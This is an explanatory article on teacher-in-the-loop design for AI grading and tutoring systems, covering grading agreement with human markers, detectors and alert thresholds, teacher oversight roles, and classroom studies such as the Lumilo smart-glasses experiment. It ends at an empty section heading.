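# Teacher-in-the-loop design for AI feedback systems: alerts, human oversight and the division of labour in classrooms

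## What it means to keep a teacher in the loop

Teacher-in-the-loop design is an approach to educational software in which an AI system marks students' work, comments on it or tutors them, while a teacher can see, change or stop what the system does, before or after it happens. In the OECD's 2024 international survey of teachers, an average of 36% used AI to teach or support learning, according to Tushara's *S'pore teachers teach and mark less, but work longer*. The note for Spain in the OECD's *TALIS 2024 Results* (2024) lists marking student work (22%) and writing feedback or messages to parents (21%) among the least frequent uses of AI.

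Suppose a maths teacher has 30 students in the room, all solving equations with an AI tutor on their laptops. The teacher's screen shows last night's homework, which is 150 short answers, five from each student. A language model has drafted a score and a comment for each answer. The software could tell the teacher that one student has got the same step wrong four times, that another has typed nothing for six minutes, or that nine students share a mistake with minus signs. It could also flag the 12 homework answers with the least certain scores, or a conversation in which a student kept asking the tutor for the answer until it gave one. If the software sent all of this at once, the teacher would read almost none of it, because they have a class to run.

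How much each of these messages matters depends on what is at stake for the student. "You subtracted 5 from one side only" is formative feedback, meant to help a student improve, and if it is slightly off, the student may lose ten minutes. The 14 out of 20 on the end-of-year report is a summative grade, which records attainment and has consequences, such as which maths class the student joins next year. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 19 school teachers, over 56% of whom used AI for formative assessment. Those teachers valued the written comments but distrusted automated scores for summative purposes. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), a study with secondary teachers, many students questioned the AI's scores, especially when a warm comment came with a low grade, and teachers often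 had to step in and explain.

### Four kinds of tool

An intelligent tutoring system guides a student step by step through problems and adapts to their answers. EduTechWiki's *Intelligent tutoring system* divides it into an expert model, a student model and a tutoring model. The expert model can solve the problems, the student model holds what the software infers about the student's knowledge, and the tutoring model compares the two to control the interaction. Given 3x + 5 = 20, the expert model contains the valid next steps. If a student writes 3x = 25, which is not one of them, the tutor shows a hint about subtracting 5, and the student model records a weakness in that skill.

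Tian and colleagues built software that grades with a general-purpose language model, so it needs no store of solved steps. It sends the model one student's answer along with the question, the scoring rubric, sample answers at different score points and instructions, all of which stay the same for the whole class. The model returns a score and a comment tied to the rubric. They tried four models, all since superseded, on 822 answers from Massachusetts state tests that trained markers had already scored. In maths, the models gave exactly the human score on 54% to 84% of answers and came within one point on at least 97%. At those rates, between 5 and 14 students in a class of 30 would get a different score on a question from the one a trained marker would give, nearly always by a single point. Agreement was lower in writing, where the best model matched the human score for written expression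 and conventions on 51% of answers and the worst on 27%. Researchers usually summarise agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point one. They generally want it above 0.70. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 in maths and from 0.39 to 0.78 in written expression.

A chatbot tutor generates its replies during the conversation, so a student can ask it anything, but nobody checks the replies before the student sees them. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) lists the risks for minors: invented explanations, uneven teaching quality, leaks of private information, and answers given so readily that they undermine learning. Teachers can set some limits in advance, for instance by instructing the chatbot to give hints and never a final answer. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026)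 argues that teachers must be able to set such limits and to override the chatbot, because they are legally and professionally responsible for their students.

A dashboard is a screen that shows a teacher data on students' work, live or after the lesson, such as common misconceptions or which students have struggled for a long time, but it does no teaching itself. *The TA Framework* (An, Holstein and colleagues, 2020) describes other displays researchers have tried for the same purpose, including desk lamps that change colour with each student's level of concentration and Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses that shows symbols floating above students' heads. Because everyone in the room could see the lamps, some students began to talk openly about being stuck or bored. The teachers who helped design Lumilo wanted the information kept private because the most useful parts could stigmatise a student.

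### From essay scoring to chatbots

Computers were marking essays decades before they could comment on them. Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) describes how at least four teachers independently judged each of 272 school essays, which clerks typed onto punched cards. A program then counted 30 surface features, which Page called "proxes" because they stood in for qualities that no program could measure. For example, the share of uncommon words stood in for apt word choice. A regression found the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgements. Page then compared five judges, four teachers and the computer, on 138 essays that had not been used to set the weights. The results table does not identify which judge was the computer. Any two judges' scores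 correlated between 0.44 and 0.61, and Page concluded that for practical purposes nobody could tell the five apart.

The program agreed with the teachers about as well as they agreed with one another, though the teachers did not agree closely. It largely ignored word order, and the best single predictor of a good grade was how much the length of a student's words varied. Such a score doesn't show a student what to improve, and Page expected that writing suitable comments would sometimes be difficult for any system then foreseeable. He soon put the project aside because students wrote by hand and the personal computer did not exist. "The technology was not there," he told Education Week (1995). When large examinations later adopted automated scoring, it often replaced the second of two human markers, and another person settled any gap of more than one point between the scores. This was an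 early case of routing, which means sending some cases to a person and letting the system handle the rest.

Tutoring software had been designed for students. In 2002 Kalina Yacef proposed the "intelligent teaching assistant", a system meant for teachers as well. The example was the Logic-ITA, which gave undergraduates immediate feedback as they practised formal proofs and kept a record of their mistakes. In *Making Large Class Teaching More Adaptive With the Logic-ITA*, Yacef (2004) reports that staff could follow students' problems in real time and used this information to adapt their teaching of a large class.

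Baker (2016), in *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans*, asked whether tutoring software needed to be intelligent. The systems that tens or hundreds of thousands of students used were far simpler than the research prototypes. ASSISTments, a maths tutor, offered fixed hints and moved students on once they got three problems right in a row. The next morning the teacher could look up what the class had got wrong, and often reworked the lesson around it. Baker thought this division of labour had advantages. Automated responses are slow to build. One on-screen character that reacted to students gaming the software took several months. They are also brittle. Encouragement loses its effect when a student has read it a dozen times, and software can't easily detect that a student has started to cry. Baker granted that teachers differ in skill, so the same report will lead to good help in one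 classroom and very little in another. The argument also relies heavily on which products had spread, and a simple product may spread because it is cheap.

Language models have since made building time less of a problem. A general-purpose model can respond to an answer that no designer foresaw, and a teacher can set up a grader by writing instructions in ordinary language, whereas older scoring programs needed a specialist to train them on a large set of marked essays. Teachers and students now accept comments, the part Page found hardest, more readily than any other part, while Tian and colleagues found both groups sceptical of the numerical scores. But the systems are still brittle, and chatbots now give students replies that no adult has read.

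### What an alert can get wrong

No teacher can follow 30 such conversations at once, so most live designs rely on alerts. An alert is a message that directs the teacher's attention to one student, answer or conversation. It depends on a detector, the rule or model that turns a student's logged actions into a judgement such as "stuck", and a threshold, the value at which the alert goes out.

Suppose four of the 30 students are stuck. If the software flags anyone with two wrong attempts in a row, it might flag those four plus six others who would have sorted themselves out. The six extra alerts are false alarms, and each may send the teacher across the room unnecessarily. If the threshold is five wrong attempts instead, the software might flag only three students, two of whom are stuck. That leaves one false alarm, but also two misses, students who needed an alert and got none. Moving the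 threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and it takes a better detector to reduce both. Misses are also harder to notice, because the teacher discovers a false alarm on reaching the student's desk, but nothing on the screen shows a miss.

Teachers make a related error called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. Suppose the grader gives 1 out of 4 to a student who solved the problem by an unusual but correct method. The teacher could read the working but, with most of the 150 answers still to go, sees the 1, finds the layout unfamiliar and confirms the score. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act asks the people who oversee AI systems to stay alert to this bias.

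### Three places where a teacher can stand

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement in AI systems by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a "gate" if nothing goes out without their contribution, and a "switch" if the output goes out anyway and they can only step in, live or later. Baum and Laux keep the phrase "in the loop" for gates. Usage in education is looser, and "teacher in the loop" here covers both.

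A teacher who acts as a gate approves everything before students see it. At 30 seconds an answer, the 150 homework answers take 75 minutes. With five such classes, that is more than six hours a week, out of the 46.9 that teachers in England worked on average in 2025, according to the government's *Working lives of teachers and leaders wave 4 summary report*. Rewriting takes longer than reading. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) examines 1,349 AI comments that 117 teachers edited, often by cutting them substantially. Practice may not help much. In December 2026, EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* described seven maths teachers who used ChatGPT to fit word problems to their students' interests and kept having to correct the results. Candace Walkington, who led the study, said the effort had not shrunk in three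 years, even with training. Some teachers do not mind the work, and those in *AI as a Teaching Partner* described it as a chance to put the comments in their own voice. But students have to wait for approval, and teachers in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) valued AI partly because first comments came back sooner.

Full approval may not be the safest position under time pressure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. It also hides patterns across groups of students. Tian and colleagues cite research from the testing organisation ETS, which found that ChatGPT scored Asian American students' writing 1.1 points lower than human graders did on a six-point scale, compared with 0.9 points lower for white, Black and Hispanic students.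 A teacher approving one essay at a time would not see that 0.2-point difference.

In the second position, the teacher handles only the cases the system sends. These are alerts about students during the lesson and, in marking, typically answers with a low confidence score, which estimates how likely the AI's grade is to be right. Checking twelve doubtful answers at two minutes each takes 24 minutes instead of 75. The teacher is a gate for any grade the software holds back until someone decides, and a switch for a live alert, because the tutor carries on with the student in the meantime. The weakness is that the teacher doesn't see cases the system does not send, such as a stuck student below the alert threshold or a wrong grade with a high confidence score. Live monitoring also depends on sustained attention, which fades over time.

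The third position is to review afterwards, by reading a sample of conversations or checking the totals. The teacher chooses when to review and how much to read, but by then students have already received any wrong explanations. Baum and Laux point out that the length of the delay does not define this position. A teacher who checks Friday's grades on Sunday and releases them on Monday is still approving them, because the teacher can correct a grade before it takes effect.

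Reviewing AI conversations afterwards can be dispiriting. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week between an AI assistant and the course's 159 students. That minimum would cover about a quarter of the conversations if every student held only one a week. The tutors found the load manageable but the task repetitive, and they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The comments had no effect for the first two months because the lecturer wanted to judge their quality first. The team used them only once, to revise the assistant's instructions in week 9. One tutor called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more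 interesting, but they remained unsure of its effect to the end. A study of eight tutors on one course cannot show how common this is, though a schoolteacher who reads chat logs in the evening and never learns what came of the corrections would be in much the same situation.

A school can use different levels of oversight for different tasks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the level to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that is high-value or affects vulnerable people. The maths teacher could let the AI give practice hints and check a sample later, respond to alerts during the lesson, and read every answer that counts towards the end-of-year grade.

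## How a system picks the students to flag and tells the teacher

Suppose one of the maths teacher's students is solving 3x + 5 = 20 and enters 3x = 25. The tutor marks the step wrong and logs the student's name, the time, the skill involved and the result. It also logs any request for a hint. A detector reads the log as it grows and keeps a running measure for each student, such as the share of recent steps they got wrong or the time since their last click. When the measure passes the threshold, the software sends an alert to the teacher's device. The teacher can walk over at once or, in many systems, open a second screen to see what triggered the alert.

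Each stage removes detail. Several lines of algebra become a list of right and wrong steps, the list becomes the judgement "struggling", and the teacher sees a red question mark. Lumilo, the smart glasses that show symbols above students' heads, is a good case for following these choices, because its builders at Carnegie Mellon University made them with teachers and recorded what changed. *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019) describes how students worked in Lynnette, a tutor for linear equations. Detectors processed their actions and sent the results through a learning management system to the teacher's headset, a Microsoft HoloLens.

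### What the detectors count

Idleness is the easiest state to detect. Lumilo showed a "Zzz" above any student who had logged no work for two minutes, according to The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning*. *Who to Help?*, by Jin, Borchers and colleagues, used the same two-minute rule in 15 American school classes that were learning with MATHia, another maths tutor. The rule measures gaps in the log exactly, but it can't distinguish a daydreaming student from one working the problem out on paper.

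Other detectors flag students who don't use the tutor as intended. Hints usually become more specific as the student asks for more, and the last one often gives the answer away. In hint abuse, the student clicks quickly through the hints to reach the answer without thinking. In rapid guessing, the student enters answers too fast to have worked them out. Designers often group these two together as "misuse" or "gaming the system". In hint avoidance, the student keeps making errors but doesn't open the hints that might help. Using too many hints or too few can therefore set off an alert, and the designers decide how many is reasonable.

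Struggle is harder to define, because a student who gets things wrong may still be learning. Researchers call the unproductive kind "wheel-spinning", after a car stuck in mud. *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) restates a widely used rule proposed by Joseph Beck and Yue Gong. A student is wheel-spinning on a skill if they fail to get three attempts right in a row within their first ten opportunities to practise it. The rule is easy to check by hand, but it gives odd results in borderline cases. A student who gets seven attempts wrong and then three right counts as having mastered the skill, while one who keeps getting two right and then one wrong counts as wheel-spinning, despite getting seven out of ten right.

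Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with another, which waits until one more right or wrong answer would barely change the software's prediction for the student's next step. If the predicted chance of success is near its ceiling by then, the rule counts the skill as mastered. Otherwise, it labels the student as wheel-spinning. They applied both rules to two sets of algebra data from MATHia and one set from a geometry tutor. Among the cases that at least one rule labelled as wheel-spinning, the two agreed on only 22%, 14% and 42% respectively. In the first algebra set, Beck and Gong's rule found wheel-spinning in 6.6% of cases and the other rule found it in 24.2%. The comparison can't show which rule is better, because there was no independent record of which students were stuck. But two products designed to flag "struggling students" could flag largely different students, depending on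 the rule each uses.

Beck and Gong's rule is also slow, because it can identify wheel-spinning only after ten attempts. Researchers therefore train models to predict the result earlier. By the fourth attempt, one of the two strongest models that Zhang and colleagues tested found 63.5% of the cases that the rule would later label as wheel-spinning, and 77.2% of the cases it flagged were correct. In the first three attempts, almost every model scored below 20% on both measures because the log contained so little data. A simpler model that used only the student's percentage of correct answers came close to the others in most of the tests, though its performance was less steady.

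Struggle may also be the state teachers are most likely to overlook. Jin and colleagues matched 1.6 million logged student actions with the moments when teachers recorded helping someone. If a student had been idle during a 15-minute stretch, the odds that the teacher helped them were about three times as high. Struggle made no detectable difference, although the estimate was imprecise. The struggling students were the ones who turned to the software's hints. A teacher can spot an idle student from across the room, whereas a student who is stuck may be typing steadily. But the teachers also had a dashboard that showed who was idle, so some may have been responding to the dashboard rather than to what they saw in the room.

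### What teachers asked for

The Lumilo team began by asking five maths teachers what superpowers they would want while their students worked with an AI tutor. All five wanted to see students' thought processes and to know who was truly stuck and who was almost there and needed only a nudge. They said students often raised their hands when they didn't need help, while many of those who needed it most didn't raise theirs. Knowing whether a student "really knows" something ranked lower, even though tutoring software commonly reports the percentage chance that a student has mastered each skill. Some teachers found these percentages hard to act on. They wanted to catch students as they went wrong, before they moved on to another problem.

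Teachers had asked for help in dividing their time, but when the researchers showed them sketches of a system that nudged them to leave one student and go to another, they consistently rejected it. "I don't need that," one said. They much preferred a display that showed who might need help and let them decide what to do. Later, in more realistic trials, teachers did ask for suggestions, including questions they could use to start a conversation with a student. The researchers concluded that any suggestions would have to respect teachers' autonomy and match their goals.

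The first prototype was a pair of plastic spectacle frames and a picture of a classroom on a computer screen. When a teacher put the frames on, a researcher pressed a button and labels appeared over the students in the picture. Teachers in these and later sessions wanted one simple symbol for each student, because more would be too much to take in while teaching. If they looked at the symbol, a short explanation could appear, and a click could open the full details.

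The teachers also wanted a symbol for students who were doing well. A screen full of problems would be discouraging, and the symbol would help a teacher praise those students or notice that the work was too easy. Jin and colleagues later defined "doing well" as an error rate below 20% over the last ten actions. Some information only made sense as a sequence. For example, a student who goes idle after ten minutes of errors has probably given up, and a teacher would handle that differently from a student who had never started.

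The detail screen listed the skills a student was having trouble with and, under each one, errors the student had recently made. Teachers considered these examples essential. In *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021), the designers report that teachers often used them to second-guess the software and look for a deeper cause. If the software reports trouble with subtraction, for example, the errors might show that the student subtracts correctly but only from one side of the equation. *Teacher Noticing and Student Learning in Human-AI Partnered Classrooms* (Karumbaiah, Borchers and colleagues, 2023) compared how often teachers looked at a student, opened the detail screen and walked over. Only opening the screen helped to explain learning gains, and the link was small and does not show that the screen caused them.

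Teachers wanted this information kept from classmates, but five of the eight also wanted to choose what to share with each class. They thought a public display might motivate a high-achieving class and demoralise a weaker one. Several also suggested a button that would let a student ask for help without the class knowing. Pressing it would show a raised hand in the teacher's glasses.

Four of the original five teachers had wanted to know which students were making a lot of careless errors. Yet when the researchers put that label into the first prototype, all three teachers who tried it were very uncomfortable with a computer judging a student's motivation. The log can show that a student answered quickly and got it wrong, but calling the error careless is an explanation of why it happened. A teacher who gives that explanation usually knows things that the log doesn't contain, such as how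 the student normally works or what happened at break.

### Testing the detectors on replayed lessons

The researchers wanted teachers to experience receiving alerts for a whole lesson, which a still picture can't show. They put name tags at the empty seats of a computer lab and replayed the logs of a real 40-minute class on the screens at the original speed. Five teachers separately walked round wearing the glasses and said what they would do if the students were there. The data came from classes that their schools had labelled remedial, average or advanced.

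The teachers could compare each symbol with the work on the student's screen, so they noticed when a detector was too sensitive, not sensitive enough or missed something important. The researchers adjusted the detectors between sessions, and sometimes during them. The "struggling" indicator was at first a threshold on the student's recent error rate, which does little to distinguish students who make mistakes and recover from those who make no progress. Over several sessions, the team added a check for hint avoidance and another for students who had used the hints well and were still stuck. Those students especially need the teacher because they have already used the help available in the tutor.

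The team also made the question mark glow brighter the longer a student stayed stuck. Teachers had said they wanted to "fight the biggest fires first", and a symbol that is only on or off looks the same after 30 seconds as after ten minutes. Teachers were also often unsure whether a student would get through a difficulty alone in the next few minutes. They could wait while the question mark was faint and go over if it kept getting brighter. The researchers added a reminder that a teacher could attach to a student for the same purpose.

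By the last two sessions, teachers seldom disagreed with the alerts. This is only limited evidence that the alerts picked the right students, because the researchers had been adjusting the detectors to fit teachers' judgements, and teachers can be wrong about who needs help. The replays allowed a stricter check, since the researchers already knew how each student had done on a test after the original lesson. In six further replays, teachers wearing the glasses spent more time beside the seats of students who had learned least. In later classroom trials, students learned more when their teachers used Lumilo.

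Teachers wanted to know exactly which actions had set off a misuse alert, so that they could justify it to the student. They were more willing to accept a hard-to-explain algorithm for detecting struggle, provided it found students sooner. This makes sense because a false struggle alert leads the teacher to offer unneeded help, while a false misuse alert may lead the teacher to accuse a student of cheating the system. If the student objects, an alert on the teacher's glasses is not enough to justify the accusation.

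One misuse alert in a live classroom was right about the student's behaviour but could have misled a teacher about the reason for it. The glasses showed "Abusing hints?" above a student whom the teacher thought unlikely to abuse them. The student was colour-blind and couldn't distinguish the green that the tutor used for correct steps from the red it used for wrong ones, and so had come to rely on the hints. Another teacher saw that a normally diligent student had been idle for more than five minutes, and found the student playing online games. When asked how things were going, the student said that a relationship had ended over the weekend, and the teacher allowed a day off from maths. Both teachers knew their students well enough to find the alerts surprising, whereas a supply teacher might have told the students to get on with their work.

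### False alarms in a class of 30

The number of correct alerts depends on the detector, the threshold and how many students are stuck. Suppose that, in the earlier class of 30 with four students stuck, the detector catches 75% of stuck students and wrongly flags 15% of the others. It would flag three of the four stuck students and about four of the other 26. The teacher would get about seven alerts, fewer than half of them correct, and no alert for one of the stuck students.

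The table shows, with invented percentages, what might happen if the teacher moved the threshold.

| Threshold | Stuck students flagged | Other students flagged | True alerts | False alarms | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 50% | 4% | 2 | about 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 75% | 15% | 3 | about 4 | 1 |
| Loose | 100% | 35% | 4 | about 9 | 0 |

With the middle threshold and a harder lesson in which 12 of the 30 students are stuck, the detector gives nine true alerts and about three false alarms, so three-quarters of its alerts are right. In an easy lesson with only one stuck student, it gives about four false alarms and at most one true alert. The detector performs identically in all three lessons. A teacher therefore can't use a developer's accuracy figures to judge how far to trust the alerts without also having some idea of how many students are stuck.

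Whether four false alarms are too many depends on how much time they take and what harm they do. Holstein and Aleven report that teachers using Lumilo spent an average of about 24 seconds on each visit to a student, and often said no more than "So what should you do next?" At that rate, four unnecessary visits take about a minute and a half, and the nine false alarms under the loose threshold take less than four minutes. That may be acceptable for struggle alerts if it means finding every stuck student. It would not be acceptable for misuse alerts, where a false alarm also damages the student's trust. The table also covers only one moment. A live detector keeps checking throughout the lesson, so false alarms accumulate, and a teacher who has made several unnecessary visits may stop responding to alerts.

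The harder lesson has a different problem. Most of its 12 alerts are right, but the teacher can't answer them all at once. During the replays, seeing more clearly who was struggling made teachers more aware that they couldn't reach everyone, and some found choosing whom to help stressful. Their main suggestion was a threshold they could change during the lesson, since they could handle more alerts in some classes than in others. A stricter threshold would shorten the list, but the students who dropped off it would still be stuck.

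After using the glasses in class, another teacher suggested two features that Lumilo lacked. One would let teachers tell the system when an alert was wrong, so that it would adapt. The other would let students see what the software had inferred about them and challenge it, with the teacher deciding each case.

### Getting the teacher's attention

An alert also has to reach a teacher who is busy with something else. Teachers told the Lumilo team that a screen could draw their attention away from students' faces and posture, which tell them much of what they know about the class. Glasses let them keep watching the class. The team also added a soft sound for when a student behind the teacher was misusing the tutor. Only the teacher could hear it, and it seemed to come from the student's seat. But the glasses were too heavy to wear comfortably for long, according to The Hechinger Report's *These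 glasses give teachers superpowers*, and a school is more likely to have laptops and perhaps smartwatches.

*Enacting Instructor Attention in Real Time* (Barreto Luna, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) compared laptop and watch alerts at a Canadian university. Ten people aged 20 to 25, who did not need teaching experience, gave a short prepared lecture to three helpers acting as students. The speakers believed that an AI system was monitoring the room, but a researcher near the podium sent every alert by hand so that detector errors would not affect the results. In one condition, a nearby laptop flashed red and blue until the speaker pressed a key. In the other, the speaker's watch vibrated briefly, and the speaker tapped the watch face to acknowledge the alert. Each speaker received seven alerts of each kind.

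Speakers acknowledged the watch's vibration after 1.84 seconds on average and the laptop's flashing screen after 4.08 seconds, and all ten were faster with the watch. More important in practice, four responses to the laptop took more than ten seconds, while every response to the watch took less than three. Speakers also rated the watch as less demanding. But they were less accurate with it, responding correctly to 92.9% of alerts compared with 98.6% for the laptop. They missed four of the 70 vibrations and one of the 70 flashes, and one speaker responded to a vibration that wasn't an alert.

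With so few errors, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the difference in speed was large and consistent. It matters more for a school that speakers only had to show they had noticed something, whereas a real alert has to identify a student and preferably give a reason. A single buzz can do neither, so the teacher would still have to look at a screen. Two seconds also make little difference to a student who has been stuck for five minutes. The better argument for the watch is that a teacher facing the class is less likely to go a long time without noticing an alert. The researchers suggest combining the two, with a vibration for urgent, simple alerts and a screen for anything that needs interpretation.

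### Alerts from written answers, AI chats and faces

Lumilo's detectors rely on each step in an equation being either right or wrong. A 12-year-old's explanation of why water runs off a car park is harder to score, and until recently a teacher who wanted to know what the class had misunderstood had to read all the answers. *LearnLens* (Srivastava, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a dashboard that uses a language model to analyse the answers instead. After a middle-school Earth science lesson, the software collects students' written answers and shows the teacher a sample of them, a word cloud, and a summary of what the class understood and where it went wrong. The dashboard used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken.

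The summaries of what students understood were mostly reliable from the start, but the lists of misconceptions weren't. An early version confused the unit's topic, rainfall and runoff, with the wider water cycle, and advised teachers to emphasise material that was not in the curriculum. The researchers reduced such errors by adding the curriculum's goals, the questions and sample correct answers to the model's instructions. But better instructions may not fix the way LearnLens selects common misconceptions, which depends on the language model rather than on a number that someone can change, as in Lumilo. One item LearnLens produced concerned a single student who had described absorption as involving electrons, and another warned that misspellings such as "absorps" could lead to misunderstanding.

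The two teachers who reviewed the dashboard didn't mind. They found the item about electrons useful, since their students had not yet studied chemical bonding, and one decided to put "absorption" on the vocabulary list because of the spelling errors. They trusted the model to describe what students had written, but one was wary of its advice on what to teach next, because that advice would have to be based on something other than the students' answers. Both teachers had helped to design the dashboard, and a researcher operated it for them during the interview, so their approval is encouraging but does not show how a teacher would use it alone.

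When students get help from a chatbot, the teacher may need alerts about the chatbot's behaviour as well as the students'. In *ClassAid*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a system for this in a graduate data visualisation course with 54 students, an instructor and two assistants. Each student had a chatbot that the staff could set to give hints, give code, choose between the two, or stay silent. The staff could change this setting for one student or for everyone at any point in the lesson.

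Most of the monitoring led to action by the AI and never reached the staff. If a student did nothing for 240 seconds, the AI could offer help unasked. The designers chose twice Lumilo's limit because programmers often stop to read. To avoid pestering students, they allowed at most two triggers for pauses in any five minutes, and a two-minute gap before the AI could step in again without a request or a failed run of the code. Alerts to the staff had separate thresholds:

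- The AI, when left to choose, had given a student code three times in a row, which could mean the student was relying on it too much.
- A student had clicked "dislike" on three of the AI's replies within one task.
- A student had finished a task in under three minutes, which suggested that they had hardly engaged with it.

In a session with 50 minutes of programming, the software logged 394 occasions for the AI to step in unprompted but sent the staff only 15 alerts. Eight were about students who had finished very quickly, four about repeated code and three about dislikes. The dislike alerts probably miss a lot, because students disliked only 24 of the 1,107 messages they received, and a student who gets a bad answer but doesn't dislike it won't trigger one.

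The staff did much more than respond to alerts. They read the logs of 46 of the 54 students, changed the mode individually for 22, and helped five in person. One student who kept asking for answers found the AI switched to silent and asked why, which led to a conversation about thinking independently. The instructor also saw a cluster of similar errors on the dashboard, traced it to a concept missing from the introduction, and explained that concept to the whole class. The instructor said the system made the class easier to follow. But the study had no comparison group, and three adults shared the work. A schoolteacher alone with 30 students could not read such a large share of the logs during a lesson and would have to rely much more on the alerts.

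Emotion alerts concern how students feel rather than what they do. Some of the teachers who worked on Lumilo had asked for such alerts so they could help a frustrated student before the student gave up. In *Responding to AI-generated emotional alerts*, Swidan studied the Dash4Emotion system with one teacher and eight high-achieving high-school students who were solving geometry problems. Video, system logs and interviews showed five recurring ways the alerts entered into the teacher's decisions. The alerts drew the teacher's attention to particular students or moments, and the teacher interpreted them alongside what the students were visibly doing and how demanding the problem was.

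That resembles how teachers used Lumilo's alerts, but an emotion alert is harder to check. A teacher who doubts a "struggling" symbol can look at the student's recent errors. Frustration leaves no such record, and a student who frowns may be concentrating. A case study of eight strong students can show how a teacher responds to the alerts, but not how often the alerts are right. The objection to a computer judging carelessness applies at least as strongly to judging frustration, and EU law now largely prohibits AI systems from inferring students' emotions in schools.

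## What live alerts and class reports change in teaching and learning

A correct alert can still make no difference if the teacher already knew the student was stuck or gives help that doesn't work. The fullest evidence on both points comes from Lumilo, the smart glasses from Carnegie Mellon, because its builders measured where teachers spent their time and then ran a randomised experiment on what students learned.

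### Where teachers spend their time

To learn what teachers did without the glasses, observers first recorded how long each of four teachers spent with each student in seven classes using the Lynnette algebra tutor. All four teachers said they tried to give most of their time to students they expected to struggle. But Holstein and colleagues found no significant link between the time a student got and either the student's score on a test before the lessons or later learning, measured by the score on a second test after allowing for the first.

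Six other teachers then wore Lumilo in the replayed lessons described earlier. The glasses recorded how many seconds each teacher spent within four feet of a seat. The researchers shuffled the names and seating each time, and neither the teachers nor the software had the test scores.

| | Live classes, no Lumilo | Replayed classes, with Lumilo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers | 4 | 6 |
| Classes | 7 | 3 |
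| How time was recorded | Observers' coding | Sensors in the glasses |
| Link between time and first test score | 6.29 (not significant) | −4.66 |
| Link between time and later learning | −5.49 (not significant) | −21.19 |

A negative number means students with lower scores got more time. The figures appear to be in seconds per standard deviation of score. If so, a replayed student who had learned one standard deviation less than expected got about 21 extra seconds in a 40-minute lesson. That is close to one extra visit, since visits in real classes with Lumilo averaged 24 seconds.

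In a live class, teachers may spend more time with struggling students, and their help may then raise those students' scores, so the two effects can cancel out in the data. In a replay, the students had finished the lesson and taken the second test long before the teacher walked in, so the teacher's time could not have affected their learning. The link between teacher time and learning must therefore come from teachers going to students whose work showed signs of trouble, as the alerts should prompt them to do.

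This advantage also makes the two groups hard to compare. If a teacher in a live class noticed a stuck student and helped, and the student then did well on the test, that student would look in the data like one who never needed help. The data would therefore show little sign that the teacher had chosen well. The replay teachers also had no raised hands or misbehaviour to deal with. They were different people from the live teachers and watched different classes, and the researchers had left out advanced classes because their test scores varied too little. Holstein and colleagues called the contrast preliminary evidence, which seems right. The replays show that teachers with the glasses can find the students who need help, but four teachers in live classes can't establish how well teachers do without the glasses.

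### The 2018 experiment

Holstein and Aleven tested the glasses in a classroom experiment with 343 middle-school students in 18 classes, taught by eight teachers at four schools. All the teachers had taught maths for at least five years and had used AI tutors before. Students took a 15-minute test on linear equations, worked with Lynnette for two class sessions and then took another 15-minute test. The results cover 286 students, because the researchers excluded 57 who missed at least one day.

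They randomly assigned whole classes to three conditions, balancing the assignment within each teacher's classes so that differences between teachers would matter less:

- **No glasses.** The teacher walked round and looked over students' shoulders, as usual in a lesson with an AI tutor.
- **Plain glasses.** The teacher wore a stripped-down Lumilo with no symbols or analysis. It could only show, from a distance, what was on a chosen student's screen.
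- **Full Lumilo.** The teacher had the same view of screens, plus the symbols above students' heads and the detail screens listing each student's difficulties.

Students learned most with full Lumilo, and its advantage over each of the other conditions was statistically significant. The comparison with no glasses is demanding because those students also had a tutor that had done well in earlier studies. Holstein and Aleven plot the gains on a chart without giving an effect size. The Hechinger Report adds that more than half of the extra learning also appeared with the plain glasses, which matters more for a school deciding what to buy. For example, if full Lumilo had added a hypothetical ten points to a class's test score, more than five of them would have come without any alerts.

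The plain glasses let the researchers separate effects of this kind from the effects of the alerts. Comparing full Lumilo with plain glasses isolates what the analysis added. The difference between plain glasses and no glasses is harder to interpret, because it combines the effect of the teacher seeing students' screens with the students' reaction to being watched.

Tes' *‘Smart’ glasses for teachers help pupils learn* reports that students were less likely to game the tutor even when the teacher had only the plain glasses, and quotes the original paper's suggestion of a "motivational effect" from students' awareness of being monitored. Holstein told The Hechinger Report that the effect would probably fade as the novelty wore off, and did not want students to feel that the teacher was policing them. During a year of classroom trials, one student worried at the start of a lesson that the glasses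 would let the teacher "spy on us", but after several visits thought it was "awesome" that the teacher had known when to help.

The alerts may also have made students feel more closely watched, because a teacher who arrives two minutes after a student stops working seems to see everything. Some of the benefit attributed to the analysis could therefore still come from students behaving better, and a short trial can't show how much of that benefit would last.

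Teachers with full Lumilo spent much more of their time with students who had scored low on the first test, and those students improved more than similar students in the other two conditions. In the classes without the analysis, students who started ahead tended to gain more from the tutor. Full Lumilo narrowed that gap. Students with high first scores did about as well in all three conditions, perhaps because they needed little from the teacher in lessons that the tutor already handled well.

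### Did the visits do it?

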